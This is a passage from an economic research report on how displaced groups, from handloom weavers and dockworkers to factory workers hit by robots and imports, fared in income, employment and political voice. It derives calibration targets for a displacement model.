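Average earnings in the port rose 122 percent between 1953 and 1963, while hourly pay rose 44 percent, according to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor. Most of the remaining increase came from sharing the work among fewer men. Between 1963 and 1979, the years in which containers took over, average earnings rose from $5,236 to $24,029. The commission's 1979 figure includes payments under the income guarantee, so some of it was pay for hours nobody worked. Consumer prices rose to about 2.3 times their 1963 level, so real earnings roughly doubled while the number of workers fell 55 percent.

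New York's longshoremen earned about as much as production workers in manufacturing in 1963 and about 75 percent more in 1979. Federal wage statistics imply that a production worker earned about $5,200 a year in 1963 and $13,700 in 1979.

The port's total wage bill fell only about 10 percent in real terms, whereas the handloom weavers' wage bill had nearly halved by 1820. Machines made the work cheaper in both cases, but the longshoremen, unlike the weavers, could restrict entry to their trade and claim a share of the savings.

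The pattern in New York also appeared elsewhere in the United States. El-Sahli and Upward cite American research showing that dockworkers' pay advantage over workers outside transport grew during containerization and deregulation. On the West Coast, full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, roughly four times the median for full-time American workers. The average leaves out casual workers, and employers have a reason to publicize high figures, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

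### Britain's register and how it ended

Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme, established by law in 1947, created a register of dockworkers, a fee for reporting on days when there was no work, and a minimum weekly wage. In return, the men had to report daily and accept whatever work they were given. Boards with equal numbers of employer and worker representatives ran the scheme, and a levy on employers paid for it, as the Adam Smith Institute's *No more docker jobs for life* explains in its case against the system.

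From 1967 dockers had permanent jobs instead of being hired by the day, and only registered men could work in ports covered by the scheme. They still opposed containers, and refused to handle container ships at Tilbury, near London, from January 1968 to April 1970. A 1972 agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy. If a docker's employer went out of business, another had to take him on unless he accepted severance pay.

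None of this preserved the number of jobs. Between 1979 and 1987 the register fell 61 percent, a half-life of about six years, entirely through voluntary severance that the government helped to fund. The scheme protected the men already on the register, but its ports recruited only 76 dockworkers in 1988, according to Hansard (1989).

The National Dock Labour Scheme applied only to certain ports. Felixstowe, on the east coast, was outside the scheme and had about 130 stevedores in 1967. Within a few years it was Britain's largest container port. By 1987 ports outside the scheme employed 3,900 dockworkers, or 28 percent of the total. Ministers argued that the scheme was driving business and jobs away from the ports it covered.

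In April 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government announced that it would abolish the National Dock Labour Scheme. Dockers across the country walked out unofficially the next day, as the Bristol Radical History Group recounts, but the *Dock Work Act 1989* took effect in July. By 1992 employers had made more than 7,200 dockers redundant, over three-quarters of those on the register.

Shippers could use Felixstowe during a strike elsewhere, so the dockers had probably lost some bargaining power before 1989. They had also lost whatever political voice had helped them obtain the scheme from a Labour government in 1947. We can't tell from the dates which loss mattered more. But Parliament removed in a few months a guarantee that employers had failed to bargain away in seventeen years, so the security of a statutory protection depends on the political voice of the group it protects.

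### What happened to the British dockers afterward

El-Sahli and Upward used linked census records to follow men from 1971, when they were dockers, to 2011. They compared 361 of them with manual workers outside transport who were similar in age, skill, region and neighborhood. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Census | In employment | Changed occupation in the last ten years |
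|---|---|---|
| 1981 | +6.8 (2.7) | −24.3 (3.6) |
| 1991 | −1.1 (3.3) | +11.2 (5.0) |
| 2001 | +5.7 (3.8) | −9.0 (7.9) |
| 2011 | −1.2 (3.7) | – |

While the guarantee lasted, dockers were more likely than similar men to have a job. After it ended, many changed occupation, but they were about as likely as the comparison group to have a job. El-Sahli and Upward conclude that the guarantee reduced the long-run harm to dockers rather than just postponing it.

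The estimates are too imprecise to support so strong a conclusion. The 1991 figure is compatible with a loss of up to about 7.5 points, which is larger than the 4.2-point loss among telephone operators that counts as clear harm. Unskilled British men in general also did very badly in these years, so matching their record does not mean that dockers did well. About a third of dockers had left before the study begins, and the census does not record wages.

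The guarantee didn't cover the people around the docks. London's port districts lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, a fifth of their total. Between 1961 and 2011, the employment rate in British districts that had contained major ports fell 4 percentage points relative to other districts, though port closures were probably not the only reason.

### The strike of October 2024

On October 1, 2024, the ILA began a three-day strike that stopped container traffic from Maine to Texas, its first coastwide strike since 1977. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports 20,000 strikers. *US East and Gulf Coast Dockworkers Ratify New Six-Year Contract* (Parmar, 2025) reports that the resulting contract covers more than 45,000 workers. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* counts 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, which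 is probably the best figure for a model of container work.

Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract in February 2025, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). The top hourly rate, which was $39 before the contract, has been $54 since October 2026 and will reach $63 by October 2029, a total increase of 62 percent. New workers now start at $30 and need four years to reach the top rate.

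The contract bans fully automated terminals and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes until September 30, 2030. It also bars employers from using automation or AI for clerical work. Employers can install partly automated yard cranes, but must assign at least one operator to each crane while it serves trucks and ships at the same time. For other new technology, an employer must notify the union and negotiate staffing locally for up to 120 days. If negotiations fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final.

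The union therefore has no general veto. Fortune (2025) reports that the contract gives ports more leeway to modernize, and Labor Notes expects semi-automated cranes to keep spreading.

The union also had political support. President Joe Biden declined to use a 1947 law that allows presidents to interrupt such strikes, and Donald Trump backed the union on automation after winning the November election. FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding strike* reports that both sides later thanked Trump for the deal. But employers had agreed to the pay rise in October, right after the strike and before the election, so it probably came from the strike. Political support may have helped with the automation clauses, though some of them were already in the previous contract.

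### Why so few people could stop so much

Displacement can increase the bargaining power of the workers who remain. Suppose closing a port costs employers and their customers $10 million a day. If 10,000 workers strike, the loss is $1,000 a day per striker. If machines cut the workforce to 1,000 and those workers can still close the port, the loss is $10,000 a day per striker, and a given raise for every worker would cost employers a tenth as much as before.

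In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, roughly 2 percent of the ports' workforce, were negotiating a new contract. Employers warned that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). More than 110 trade associations called for a settlement (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, 2026).

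Dockworkers may be too unusual to generalize from. Ships need deep harbors, so shippers have few alternatives nearby. Unions or public boards also controlled who could do the work, and contracts or statutes stopped employers from replacing dockworkers freely. Handloom weavers had none of these advantages, and most occupations today are more like handloom weaving in this respect.

Telephone operators, like dockworkers, worked at a choke point, as their 1919 strike showed. But dialing let callers place local calls without them, whereas a container crane still needed a driver. The comparison suggests that workers can keep their bargaining power when a machine leaves a few of them essential, but probably not when it replaces them all. Port employers seem to understand this, since Labor Notes reports that they want automated equipment partly to weaken strikes. At one Long Beach terminal, autonomous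 trucks and cranes already do the work of human drivers, under an agreement with the West Coast union.

### Fewer workers, higher pay

The New York figures make the best target. Between 1963 and 1979 the workforce fell 55 percent while its pay relative to manufacturing workers rose from about 1.0 to 1.75. The relative pay figure deserves an observation error of perhaps 0.2, because the earlier average includes men who worked only part of the year. With a model error of 0.15, a model in which relative pay stays at 1.0 has an implausibility of

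$$\frac{1.75-1.0}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.15^2}} = 3.0,$$

right at the usual cutoff, and any model in which relative pay falls is rejected. To pass, a model needs a separate variable for bargaining power, which depends on whether the remaining workers can still stop production.

Britain provides a target for modeling the end of job protection. The modeled register of dockworkers should shrink with a half-life of about six years while the job guarantee is in force, then lose roughly three-quarters of its members within three years of the guarantee's abolition. A model in which employment depends only on technology will not reproduce this sudden drop, because containers had taken over most of the British trade suited to them more than ten years before abolition.

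## Industrial robots and import competition since 1990

Most of the factory workers who lost jobs to robots or Chinese imports after 1990 could vote, unlike the handloom weavers and most Black sharecroppers. Governments in the United States and Europe also publish employment, pay and election data for small areas, so researchers can measure how displacement changed income and voting in the same places, and they have better data on political voice than for any earlier episode.

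### Comparing places by their old industries

Nearly all the American studies use the same design. Robots and imports reached some industries much faster than others, and each place had its own mix of industries before they arrived. Researchers combine these two facts into a measure of exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{\text{industries}} \text{share of local jobs} \times \text{growth in imports (or robots) per worker}$$

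Suppose furniture imports rise by $10,000 for each American furniture worker, while food imports don't rise. A town with 20 percent of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of $2,000 per worker, and a town with the same share in food processing has none. Researchers compare how employment, pay or votes changed in the two towns. The towns are usually commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work.

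An American industry might import more because its own factories were failing for reasons unrelated to foreign competition. Researchers therefore predict each industry's imports or robot adoption from what happened in the same industry in other rich countries. If Chinese furniture sales also rose sharply in Germany and Australia, the cause was probably in China.

This design measures only differences between places, so it misses any effect that robots or imports had on the whole country equally, such as lower prices. A modeler therefore can't add up the local losses to get the national loss.

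### Robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020) estimates that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate (the share of people with a job) by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. According to MIT Sloan, the loss is about six jobs per robot in the area where the robot is installed, but the overall loss is smaller because other places gain from cheaper goods. The total loss is about 400,000 American jobs, less than 0.3 percent of employment.

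The places most exposed to robots after 1990 had not followed different trends before then, which supports the method. The size of the effect is less certain. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

In Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. German employers mostly kept their existing workers and moved them to new tasks, so the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer factory jobs. American telephone companies had instead dismissed existing workers, while new entrants to the labor market found other work. A modeler who uses the American robot estimate in a backtest should therefore not assume that it holds in other settings.

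Studies of individual firms often find that companies that adopt robots hire more people. In Spain, for example, adopters added jobs while competitors without robots lost them. Total employment in an area can still fall, because adopters may grow by taking business from firms that then shrink.

### Imports are not machines

Chinese imports displaced workers the way British cloth displaced Indian weavers, by offering a cheaper source of supply. No machine replaced these workers, so the episode can't be used to estimate how fast firms automate, but it can be used to study how workers and voters respond to displacement. A furniture worker whose factory closes faces much the same problem whatever the cause, with few other jobs available and many neighbors looking for them. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the local effects were similar in kind,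 though not in size, to those of the decline in coal mining.

Imports and robots also hit largely different places, so the two sets of studies measure different effects. A model should account for two further differences. In an interview with Bocconi University, the economist Italo Colantone points out that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas the firms that adopt robots are usually successful ones whose profits could in principle fund redistribution. Imports also come from foreign rivals, which gives politicians someone to blame and a readily available remedy in tariffs.

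Chinese products rose from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compares 722 commuting zones over this period. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the employment rate fell by 0.77 percentage points. It fell by 1.11 points among people with no college education and by 0.42 points among the rest. Imports per worker rose by an average of $1,840 between 2000 and 2007. In the main estimate, Chinese imports account for a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment.

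Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent per $1,000, but only outside manufacturing. Manufacturing pay did not measurably change, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, which raised the average among those who remained. A modeler who tracked only factory wages would therefore miss the harm from imports.

### Places recovered more fully than the original workers

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows both places and individual workers until 2019. The table gives the effect on a place whose exposure was one standard deviation (a typical difference between places) above average. The first three rows are percentages of the place's working-age population in 2000.

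| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

Exposed places ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had, but a smaller share of their residents were employed because population grew faster than employment. Modelers will therefore find a full recovery by 2019 if they use the number of jobs, but a recovery of less than a third of the loss if they use the employment rate.

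Most of the new jobs went to other people. Hispanic and foreign-born workers, including many who had been children in 2000, filled a large share of the new jobs, while employment fell among US-born white and Black adults without a college degree. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. Job growth was concentrated in industries that pay a given worker less than other industries would.

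Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, one standard deviation of exposure lowered employment by about 1 percentage point in 2010. In 2019, the same exposure made them 1.19 points less likely to work in manufacturing in their original area, 1.63 points less likely to work in another area, and 2.49 points more likely to work outside manufacturing in their original area. These effects add up to a loss of only about 0.3 points, so on these figures most of the fall in employment had been reversed, although Autor and colleagues call it permanent. The lasting harm was that low- and middle-paid workers were much less likely to have moved up into well-paid jobs.

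The 2019 figure also leaves out everyone who had turned 65 by then, including people whose last working years fell in the slump. *Trade Adjustment*, an earlier study by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, covers more of them. Between 1992 and 2007, workers who started out in the most exposed industries earned less in total than comparable workers and were more likely to go on disability benefits.

Few of the displaced workers moved away. Exposure made people less likely to take a job in another commuting zone, whereas standard models of local labor markets predict the opposite. A disempowerment model that lets displaced workers move freely to better places will therefore understate their losses.

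### How people voted

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied the exposure measure to American elections from 2000 to 2016. In presidential elections, more-exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate. In congressional elections, exposed places with a white majority tended to replace moderates with conservative Republicans, while those with a nonwhite majority tended to replace moderates with liberal Democrats, according to the MIT summary of the paper. Autor and colleagues describe the evidence as "strong though not definitive". If they are right, a model in which the same loss of income pushes every group's vote in the same direction would be wrong.

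Robots seem to have had a similar effect. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in local labor markets more exposed to robots, after allowing for trade, offshoring and other explanations. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

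Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and all three by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost anything that moved half a percent of voters could have decided the election. The change of president therefore makes the effect look larger than it is, and a modeler should use the estimated shift in vote share as the target instead.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used survey data on individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone who has already lost a factory job to a robot may now be driving a taxi. So they used characteristics such as age and education to estimate how likely each person would have been to work in each occupation in their region before robots spread.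 They multiplied these probabilities by how easily machines can do the work of each occupation, and by how fast the country was adopting robots. People with higher scores were more likely to support radical-right parties.

An earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also found that exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. These voters apparently did not feel that they had gained political voice, so a model that counts a large shift in votes as a gain in voice could be wrong.

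Robots may also have reduced workers' bargaining power. Anelli et al. found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. This was mainly because jobs moved from unionized industries to others, since membership did not clearly fall within the industries that automated. According to PsyPost, Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the political reaction went to the right. That is plausible but untested in these studies.

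### What the losers received

Voters can express a grievance at the ballot box without getting redress, meaning some restoration of what they lost. The English laborers who rioted in 1830 had no vote, so they could do neither through elections. In present-day democracies, researchers can measure expression and redress separately, starting with public money.

*The China Syndrome* estimates the lost earnings and the extra government payments for each $1,000 of imports per worker. It reports the payments per resident, so the table shows them multiplied by 1.4 to put everything in dollars a year per working-age adult.

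| Item | Change | Share of lost earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$549 | – |
| All government payments | +$81 | 15% |
| – Medical benefits | +$26 | 5% |
| – Retirement benefits | +$14 | 3% |
| – Disability benefits | +$12 | 2% |
| – Unemployment benefits | +$5 | 1% |
| – Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.32 | 0.06% |

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, replaced about 6 cents of every $100 lost. Several of these estimates are imprecise, including this one, but the true figure would have to be more than a hundred times larger to matter much. Disability benefits provided over thirty times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, and people generally receive them only if they stop working.

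Nearly all of the 15 percent came from programs that already existed and paid out automatically as people became poorer, sicker or old enough to retire, so even this figure does not measure what voters won. Only a policy that politicians adopted in response to these voters can show what their votes achieved.

### Tariffs that won votes but not jobs

The best candidate is the trade war of 2018–19, when the Trump administration raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21 percent. One stated aim was to bring back manufacturing jobs. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection each commuting zone's industries received, then follows employment until 2023 and presidential votes until 2024.

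The import tariffs raised the employment rate in the average place by an estimated 0.07 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 0.1 to a gain of about 0.2. They had no clear effect on earnings from work. Protected industries sold more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices. Firms in these industries raised their spending on machinery considerably more than they raised their payrolls, so the tariffs, which were meant to help displaced workers, seem to have helped pay for more machines.

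The same tariffs raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by an estimated 0.81 points. The standard error implies a range from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. People in places protected by the tariffs were no more likely than others to report that their household income had improved, which suggests that they weren't voting on a false belief about their own finances. In a 2019 poll, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 percent agreed that American consumers had to pay for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that many voters valued confronting China for its own sake.

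They also argue that this reaction was strongest where Chinese imports had done the most damage. Tariffs, foreign retaliation and farm subsidies together raised the Republican vote by 1.07 points in places with above-median exposure to the earlier imports and by 0.46 points elsewhere. But the harder-hit places also received 2.3 times as much tariff protection, enough to explain the whole gap. These figures therefore don't show that past losses made voters respond more strongly to a given tariff.

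Farmers received much more help during the trade war than displaced factory workers had. When China retaliated against American crops, the federal government paid farmers more than $23 billion between late 2018 and early 2020. The $14.3 billion paid in 2019 was roughly twenty times what Trade Adjustment Assistance paid in 2007, after adjusting for inflation. The farm payments also measurably raised local employment, which the import tariffs did not. Displaced factory workers were more numerous than farmers and lived in more closely contested states, so farmers' organization and long-established programs probably explain the difference better than their votes do.

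### Culture, immigration and the measures of exposure

Many political scientists attribute the rise of the radical right mainly to culture, such as resentment of immigrants or changing social values. Anelli and colleagues found that the effect of robots remained after they controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. They also found that automation interacted with these attitudes, which makes the split between economic and cultural causes somewhat artificial. Losing a job may make a person more hostile to immigrants, in which case controlling for that hostility removes part of the effect of displacement. The opposite shifts in white and nonwhite American districts also suggest that economic loss changed people's politics and that their identity determined the direction of the change.

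Immigration is a harder problem for the American studies because they compare places. Exposed places gained many Hispanic and foreign-born workers, particularly after 2010. Some of the shift in votes by 2016 may have been a reaction to these newcomers, and some may reflect a change in who lived and voted there.

Another objection is that the job losses look too small to explain a political upheaval. In one worked example from AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, a commuting zone loses 900 manufacturing jobs to import competition. That is one in 22 of its manufacturing workers, but only 4 or 5 of every 1,000 working-age people. The arithmetic is correct, so displaced workers alone can't have produced the backlash. But the losses may also have influenced their relatives, their neighbors and people who feared losing their own jobs next, and few of them would need to change their votes to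 produce a shift of one vote in a hundred.

Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Earlier studies of the trade war found that foreign retaliation lost Republicans more votes than protection won them, at least in the 2018 midterm elections. Autor and colleagues note that the estimated loss shrinks when researchers include the tariffs added in 2019 and use finer industry categories. Anelli and colleagues point out that comparing regions can also hide the losers, because automation creates winners and losers within the same region. A modeler should treat the spread between such studies as part of the observation error.

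### A target with votes and income kept apart

There is clearer evidence that displacement changed how people voted than that voting restored their income. A modeler can turn this into a target by requiring that a protective policy shift an enfranchised group's votes by roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points while changing the group's employment rate by no more than about 0.2 points.

The share of lost earnings that public payments replaced gives a second test. The errors in both the payments and the losses are large, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 percent. Take an observation error of 7 points and a model error of 10. A model in which voters recover everything they lose, and one in which they recover half, have implausibilities of

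$$\frac{100-15}{\sqrt{7^2+10^2}} \approx 7.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50-15}{\sqrt{7^2+10^2}} \approx 2.9.$$

The first model fails badly and the second barely passes. To pass both tests comfortably, a model needs separate coupling strengths for the effect of votes on policy and the effect of policy on income. In the trade war, the effect of votes on policy was strong enough to keep the tariffs in place under two presidents, while the effect of policy on income was close to zero.

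## What the episodes share, where they differ and what each can constrain

Three of the seven cases contain two groups with different outcomes, so the table has ten rows. For weavers and horses, the lag is the number of years from when their pay or price had halved to when their numbers had halved.

| Group | Income | Numbers | Lag | Voice, start to end | Bargaining power | Data | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
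| Handloom weavers, 1806–62 | −59% in 14 years | +30% by 1820, halved by about 1840 | About 20 years | None, then almost none | Very weak | Yearly pay, rough counts | Weak before 1820, strong after |
| Hand spinners, 1770–1834 | Fell, amount unknown | About 700,000 to almost none | Unknown | None throughout | Very weak | Two endpoints | Strong |
| English threshers, about 1830 | Lost winter pay, amount unknown | Winter unemployment up about 2 points | Unknown | None throughout | Very weak | Good on riots, poor on pay | Strong for riots, size uncertain |
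| Farm horses, 1918–60 | Price more than halved, 1915–25 | −89% in 42 years | About 18 years | None | None | Yearly counts, 5% error | Strong for numbers, weaker for price |
| US farm owners, 1930–2000 | Low in the 1930s, above average by 2002 | Farms −67% | About a decade, loosely | Strong throughout | Owned their land | Good, 10–20% error on employment | Tractors explain 27–42% of the work lost by 1960 |
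| Sharecroppers, 1930–59 | Not measured | −84% in 29 years | Unknown | Almost none, then the vote for those who moved north | Very weak | Census counts | Mixed with farm policy and migration |
| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | Incumbents later in jobs paying 5–6% less | Young operators −50 to −80% at once | None | Vote from 1920, influence not measured | Strong in 1919, weak by the mid-1920s | Excellent, but only every ten years | Very strong |
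| New York dockworkers, 1963–79 | Real pay about doubled | −55% in 16 years | Pay never fell | Vote throughout | Strong throughout | Good | Strong |
| British dockworkers, 1965–89 | Not measured | −85% in 23 years | Unknown | Protected by statute, then not | Strong, then weaker | Good, 5% error | Strong, though the decline began earlier |
| US factory workers since 1990 | −0.8% per $1,000 of imports per worker, outside factories | Employment rate −0.77 points per $1,000 | None visible | Vote throughout, little redress | Not measured | Excellent, for local areas | Strong for differences between places |

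### Pay falls first when workers can stay and accept less

Weavers' pay and horse prices fell about two decades before the numbers of weavers and horses did. Hand spinners' pay probably also fell before their numbers did, though no source gives dates for the gap. American farm families fit the pattern loosely, since low crop prices reduced their incomes in the 1930s and they left farming in large numbers only in the 1940s.

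The other groups with pay data don't fit that pattern. Telephone operators lost their jobs when their exchanges switched to mechanical dialing, but there was no detectable fall in young women's wages. New York's longshoremen earned more as their numbers fell. Where Chinese imports closed factories, the pay of the remaining factory workers did not measurably change.

The difference probably lies in who set the price. Weavers could keep working at whatever rate a manufacturer offered, and a horse stayed on the market until someone bought it. A telephone operator could not keep her job by offering to work for half pay, because the company set the wage and chose how many women to employ. The cotton industry had both arrangements. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that weavers earned piece rates that varied considerably from year to year, while factory hands earned a fixed money wage. Between 1806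 and 1820, weavers' pay fell by more than half while the factory wage hardly changed. Factory hands weren't losing their work in those years, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Early evidence on AI looks more like the operators' case. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. It finds that American companies more exposed to agents advertised fewer jobs, but the wages they advertised did not fall. A modeler who treats falling wages as the first sign of displacement could miss this. A model should therefore let either wages or the number of workers change first, depending on who sets the wage and how easily workers can leave.

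### Incumbents lose more only when employers dismiss them

Incumbent telephone operators suffered lasting harm, while people newly entering the workforce mostly found other work. American towns exposed to Chinese imports eventually gained jobs, but most went to people other than the original factory workers.

In other episodes, the burden fell on entrants. English bootmaking and American family farming shrank largely because young people stayed away. German firms that installed robots kept their workers but offered fewer factory jobs to the young. Britain's dock labor scheme protected the men on its register, but the ports it covered hired hardly anyone new. Handloom weaving fits neither pattern, because newcomers kept joining and both they and the existing weavers lost.

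The age group that loses most also varies. Telephone operators over 25 lost the most, but Feigenbaum and Gross note in an earlier draft of their study that research on declining occupations generally finds larger losses among younger or less skilled workers.

So far, AI agents seem to affect entrants more. Borri and colleagues looked at the six months after September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. At companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents, growth in advertisements for non-senior jobs was 4.5 percent lower. The effect on senior jobs was not statistically significant. We can't tell from advertisements whether the people who missed out found other work, as the would-be operators did.

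A model therefore needs a parameter for the share of a workforce cut that employers make through dismissals rather than reduced hiring. Contracts and laws affect that share, so it would be wrong to assume that incumbents always lose more than prospective hires.

### Voice does not shrink in step with economic share, on thin evidence

Only American farm owners provide a usable series for testing whether a group loses political voice as the economy needs it less. Between 1945 and 2000, agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 16 to 1.9 percent, while real subsidies roughly tripled. If public money measures voice, the coupling from economic share to voice is

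$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln(1.9/16)} \approx -0.5.$$

A coupling of 1 would mean that voice shrinks in exact proportion to economic share. Here it is negative, because subsidies grew as the share fell. Ending the series in 2012, when real subsidies were close to their 1945 level, gives a coupling of about zero. A range of −0.5 to 0 is therefore fair for this group, but this is one well-organized group in one rich country.

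We can't test this pattern on most of the other groups. Weavers, spinners, threshers and horses had no vote to lose. Factory workers keep one vote each however little they earn, so their formal voice can't track their economic share. Sharecroppers who moved north gained a voice after losing their work.

British dockworkers are the main exception. Their statutory protection lasted 42 years, through most of the collapse in their numbers, and then Parliament abolished it within months. A model in which voice declines smoothly would predict an earlier and more gradual loss of protection. Voice may last for decades and then disappear suddenly, but one case is weak evidence for building such a threshold into a model.

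### Who received compensation

Three of the nine human groups won substantial compensation. Farm owners received subsidies, New York's longshoremen received royalties and guaranteed pay, and British dockworkers received guaranteed jobs and severance pay. All three had strong organizations, and either allies in the legislature or the power to stop production.

If three of the nine groups had been chosen at random for compensation, the chance of choosing exactly these three would have been 1 in 84. But the sorting relies on hindsight. American factory workers could vote, and many of their plants had unions, yet public payments replaced only a small part of their lost earnings. If they also count as well placed, the chance that all three compensated groups would be well placed rises to 4 in 84, or about 5 percent. If every group that could vote counts, which adds the telephone operators, the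 chance rises to 10 in 84, or about 12 percent.

The vote alone was evidently not enough to get displaced operators much more than goodwill. A 1933 government report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, says that telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the operators.

Acemoglu and Johnson see the same connection between workers' power and shared gains in Britain after about 1850, when wages began to grow along with profits as more men gained the vote and unions won the right to negotiate. But railways and heavy industry were also creating new kinds of work then, so the timing alone can't show how much of the wage growth came from workers' power and how much from demand for their labor.

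### Which coupling each case can inform

| Link in the model | Best evidence | What the evidence can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Machines to income | Weavers after 1820, horse prices | Rough size |
| Machines to numbers | Telephone operators, farm horses | Size and speed |
| Pay to the adoption of machines | The weavers' boom, cheap horses in the South, the 1927 flood | Direction |
| Lost income to protest and votes | The Swing riots, robots and imports | Direction, with a wide range for size |
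| Economic share to voice | Farm owners | A range of −0.5 to 0 |
| Voice to income | Farm owners, British dockworkers, the tariffs of 2018–19 | That the effect can be large or close to zero |
| Numbers to bargaining power | New York dockworkers | That power can rise as numbers fall |

The weavers' case helps constrain the first two links but hardly constrains the link from voice to income, because their voice stayed near zero throughout. A model could reproduce their decline equally well whether it gave voice a huge effect on income or none.

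The episodes involving farm owners and dockworkers are more useful to a modeler because these groups had power. Subsidies held up farm incomes for decades, and the job guarantee protected British dockworkers from dismissal until Parliament abolished it. The tariffs of 2018–19 did almost nothing for the workers they were meant to help. The effect of political voice on income therefore seems to depend on which policies a group wins. A modeler can't use the case of New York's longshoremen to estimate this effect, because they won their money mainly through bargaining power.

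No single group has been measured well around the whole loop, from machines to income, income to voice, and voice back to income. A modeler has to take one coupling from Lancashire and another from Iowa, and the assumption that they would have worked together is at least as doubtful as any of the individual figures.

### Famous losers and mixed causes

People remember weavers and horses because they lost so badly, and a model calibrated only to such cases will predict too many disasters. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of 127 studies of industrialized economies since the 1980s, found no evidence that information technology had destroyed more work than it helped to create.

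The episodes can still show what happens to a group once a machine has taken its work, but a modeler needs broader studies to estimate how often machines take a group's work. The two kinds of study can disagree without either being wrong. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, employment in the British cotton industry doubled from 168,000 in 1788 to 336,000 in 1820, so a study of the whole industry would have found that technology created jobs, even as weavers' pay was collapsing.

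People can also overlook the workers who lose out. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote in 1919 that growing trade had soon absorbed the workers displaced by spinning machines. The Hammonds added that many economists of the time came to expect every machine to be similarly painless. Yet many English parishes were still short of work for women in 1834. Historians have written much less about hand spinners than about handloom weavers, even though there were more spinners.

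Nearly all the cases are also British or American. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that AI will spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. The German robot studies support this, since employers there protected existing workers when they adopted the same machines. A coupling estimated from American data may therefore not hold in Germany, let alone in China.

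The objection that several causes were usually at work is harder to answer. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, explains why it also applies to AI. Firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and labor shortages or rising wages can themselves lead firms to invest. Allen similarly argues that weavers' high wages made the power loom worth building.

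A model in which adoption responds to pay removes part of the problem. The telephone case deserves extra weight because the cause of automation is clearer. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, AT&T automated mainly because manual switching had become too complex in large markets, and local labor conditions mattered much less.

### When machines take over the other jobs too

Every past displacement affected only part of the workforce. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, 1.9 percent of employed American women were telephone operators in 1920, slightly below the 2.3 percent of all American workers who were cashiers in 2017. Allen estimates that one in ten British men wove cotton in the early nineteenth century. That is probably too high, because many weavers were women and children, but even by his estimate nine in ten men did other work.

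The cases show what happens when other work becomes scarce. Young women's employment fell after cutovers in the cities where the Depression was worst, and farm families stayed on the land in the 1930s for lack of city jobs. A modeler can use this variation to estimate how harm grows as outside options shrink. But machines did not also take over most of the alternatives in any of these cases, so any estimate for that situation is an extrapolation. Lee argues more generally that estimates from past conditions become hard to extend when the set of tasks and occupations is changing.

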